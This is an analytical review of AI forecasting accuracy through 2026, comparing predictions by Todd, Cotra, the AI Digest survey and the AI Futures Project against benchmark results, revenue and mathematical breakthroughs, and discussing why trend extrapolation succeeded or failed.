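Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and developments they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

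Todd joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest part of the test. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd predicted 23% for the end of 2026, but AI had already scored 53% by the end of 2025.

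Most of the panel expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April. Todd's forecast of six hours seemed on track in October.

The reviews by Epoch AI and Todd conflict less than they seem to. The AI Digest recruited its forecasters through its newsletter and on X, and half of them thought machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They were therefore likely to expect fast progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was higher than Todd's forecast for the end of 2026. The period also matters, because FrontierMath scores rose far more in the first nine months of 2026 than in all of 2025. The reviews mostly agree on the subjects they both cover, and both find that forecasters greatly underestimated revenue.

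### Which trend to extend

Todd blames much of his error on hedging. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster growth since 2024 would last or progress would return to the older trend, so he often chose a number about halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued.

This compromise can produce a large error in a forecast of time horizons. Over 21 months, a seven-month doubling time gives 8-fold growth and a four-month doubling time gives 38-fold growth. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 17-fold, which is less than half the actual growth if the faster trend continues. Hedging can still be reasonable for someone who thinks both trends are equally likely, because a forecast in the middle avoids the largest possible error, though it will be wrong whichever trend continues.

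In January 2026, Cotra also used the long-run trend to forecast the 50% horizon at the end of the year. The trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised this slightly, to 24. A four-month doubling time would have given about 46 hours. After Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, she decided that her forecast was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's chart is unreliable above 16 hours, so it could not show which forecast was more accurate.

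Todd's other mistake was to measure progress in percentage points. He now treats a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. This makes sense if progress multiplies the odds of success by a constant factor, because both changes roughly double the odds.

But even this method's forecasts depend on the starting point. FrontierMath's best score was 2% before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, and o3 raised it to 24%. A forecaster at the end of 2025 who assumed that the odds would keep growing at the previous year's rate would have predicted about 90% for September 2026 if they measured that growth from 2%, but only about 55% if they measured it from 24%. The result was 94%, but nobody could have known in advance that measuring from 2% would be more accurate.

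Extending the trend has predicted test scores and time horizons better than superforecasters and most experts have. When the trend had recently steepened, extending the newer, steeper part gave better forecasts.

### Revenue

Extending a trend did not help much in forecasting 2025 revenue. Many people in the AI Digest survey assumed revenue would grow two- or threefold in a year. The survey also gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. Even threefold growth from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, but the companies' revenue grew about 4.8-fold, to $30.4 billion.

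Applying the same 4.8-fold growth to 2026 gives about $145 billion. By the autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in about $130 billion a year. The superforecasters predicted $90 billion for the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. The AI 2027 scenario was also too low, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's prediction of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year was too high.

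Anthropic's revenue on its own has fit a simple trend surprisingly well. Its annualised revenue was about $0.9 billion at the end of 2024, and tenfold growth a year implies $90 billion at the end of 2026. It had reached $81 billion by the end of October. Two more years of tenfold growth would bring it to $9 trillion at the end of 2028, which is implausible for one company. Extending revenue trends has given more accurate forecasts than expert judgement over the past year, but Anthropic's revenue cannot keep growing at that pace for long.

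### Famous mathematical problems

Forecasters did worst on mathematical breakthroughs. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers predicted when AI would solve an important open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

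Todd had put the chance of such a solution by December 2027 at 7%. He hadn't expected AI to master FrontierMath so quickly, and he had thought that solving problems with known answers would be much easier than finding new ideas. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted the breakthroughs, in a forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

No trend line could have predicted this date directly, because AI had not yet solved any of these problems and there was no series of successes to extend. A forecaster could see that FrontierMath scores were rising but did not know what score would correspond to solving a famous problem. Most experts also failed to predict the date, although the rising scores did suggest that 2054 was too late.

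Cotra forecast more modest achievements and came closer. In January 2026 she gave a 20% chance that AI would write a paper that year good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August, AI had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs. In her review of these forecasts, *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra treats the milestone as met in spirit, with some doubt about whether AI could explain its results well enough to write the paper.

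### Effects on society

Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by late 2026. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected rapid progress overestimated how much AI would worry the public. Some of them had predicted that job losses would make AI one of Americans' main concerns.

Forecasts of how much people would use AI were too low. Most of Todd's panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. Even so, this use had not yet produced a large change in the economy.

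The AI Digest survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the dangers posed by its models. Forecasters thought increases were likely for hacking and for acting without human control, and both happened. The rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons also rose, though forecasters had given that only a 30% chance. Many had correctly doubted that AI would invent new kinds of weapon, but they underestimated how much it could help people without expert training.

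Cotra's review shows a similar contrast on a smaller scale. AI got a perfect score at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad and finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours. But she found no clear case of an AI agent organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, and organising a wedding was far beyond what agents could do. Test scores poorly predict success at such jobs, which depend on reliability and on dealing with other people. Nobody has shown that trend lines predict social effects better than expert judgement does, and forecasts of little immediate change have done well so far.

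### The biological anchors forecast

Extending trends has also produced bad forecasts. In 2020 Cotra, then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, published the "biological anchors" model. It estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. Some of the estimates came from comparisons with the human brain. The model then extended trends in chip prices, spending and algorithms to estimate when someone could afford that much compute.

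Cotra's model gave an 8% chance that the compute needed for transformative AI would be affordable by 2030 and a 46% chance by 2050. Her own median date for transformative AI was 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

The largest error was in the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. Epoch AI later estimated that the halving took about eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years reduces the compute needed 16-fold, while halving every eight months reduces it about 33,000-fold. A forecast that was right about everything else would still have overestimated the compute needed by a factor of about 2,000.

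Readers of Astral Codex Ten argued about why Cotra's forecast was too late. One suggested that social pressure had largely decided the answer in advance, so a better estimate of algorithmic progress would only have led her to adjust something else until the date sounded reasonable. Scott Alexander replied that only one study of algorithmic progress existed at the time. Cotra had rounded its estimate down, but the forecast would have been much too late even if she had rounded up. The reader answered that Cotra's 2022 revision contained about five changes, none of which simply raised that number, so she had had other ways to reach an earlier date.

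This shows that the model left room for judgement, but not that social pressure influenced the result. It also shows why forecasts that combine several trends are fragile. Biological anchors needed several growth rates and an estimate of the compute required, while METR's line needs one growth rate.

### A curve that rose too fast

AI 2027 made the opposite error. One of its curves, which assumed shrinking doubling times, put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. In August, METR measured only 25 minutes for GPT-5. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a discussion on LessWrong, called this strong evidence against the curve and doubted that any model that year would manage eight times as much. None of the models METR measured did so. Claude Opus 4.5, the leader in December, had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder.

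The forecast for December was therefore about nine times too high. But Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly four hours the following spring, so the forecast was only about four months early. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough. On such a steep curve, a small error in timing can produce a large error in the level forecast for a given date.

### The AI Futures Project's moving dates

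The AI Futures Project has changed its dates several times. The table shows when its members expected AI to take over coding or research.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI automates coding | 2027 as the most likely year |
| End of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
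| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 (all authors) |

The end-of-2025 revision attracted a lot of attention. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported a delay of about three years, with superintelligence now forecast for 2034. Part of that delay came from comparing different kinds of estimate. The authors had considered 2027 the single most likely year, but thought a later date more likely than not. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, said that their forecasts were already later than 2027 when they published the scenario, and had since moved a little later.

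By April 2026 the forecast dates were moving earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cited new METR measurements and a shorter estimated doubling time. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and reduced the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. The change was in his opinion of what the job requires, not in any measurement of AI, and at a steady four-month doubling time it alone brings the date forward by about six months.

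The change since April is larger than the difference between the dates, because a superhuman researcher is a harder goal than an automated coder. In April the group estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in AI 2027, and by August it had raised its estimate to 70–90%, according to Todd. In November Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

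The group has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later in response to new evidence, which is reasonable, but a date that moves by years within a few months isn't a firm basis for a plan. METR's measurements changed much less than the dates the group derived from them.

Many forecasters also claim too much precision. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked his readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030 and had them give ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On one question, about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so different that at most half could be right. In *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025), Carlini found similar overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected too much of AI and among those who expected too little.

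### Which forecasts get scored

The choice of forecasts to score may make the record look better or worse than it should. Cotra says she chose her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and that this also makes them easier for AI. Naam finds the same bias in benchmarks generally. Reviews of such forecasts will tend to find that AI progressed quickly, because tasks with slower progress are harder to turn into forecasting questions.

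Successful predictions are also easier to remember. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Schrittwieser's eight-hour forecast alongside much bolder ones. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, said that by the next year AI would probably do any job on a computer better, faster and more cheaply than a person. Tests of real work in 2026 show that it could not. Citing only Schrittwieser's forecast would make predictions of rapid progress look more reliable than they were.

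The AI Digest survey and the 2022 tournament largely avoid this problem, because their organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers. The survey's forecasters were unusually optimistic about the speed of progress, while the tournament's experts came from several fields and only a few worked on AI.

All of these forecasts cover a period in which AI progress continued or sped up, so the people who predicted the most growth tended to score best. Covid-19 forecasters' errors changed direction once cases began to fall. METR's time horizon has not yet had a lasting slowdown, so its record can't show how quickly people who extend the trend would notice one.
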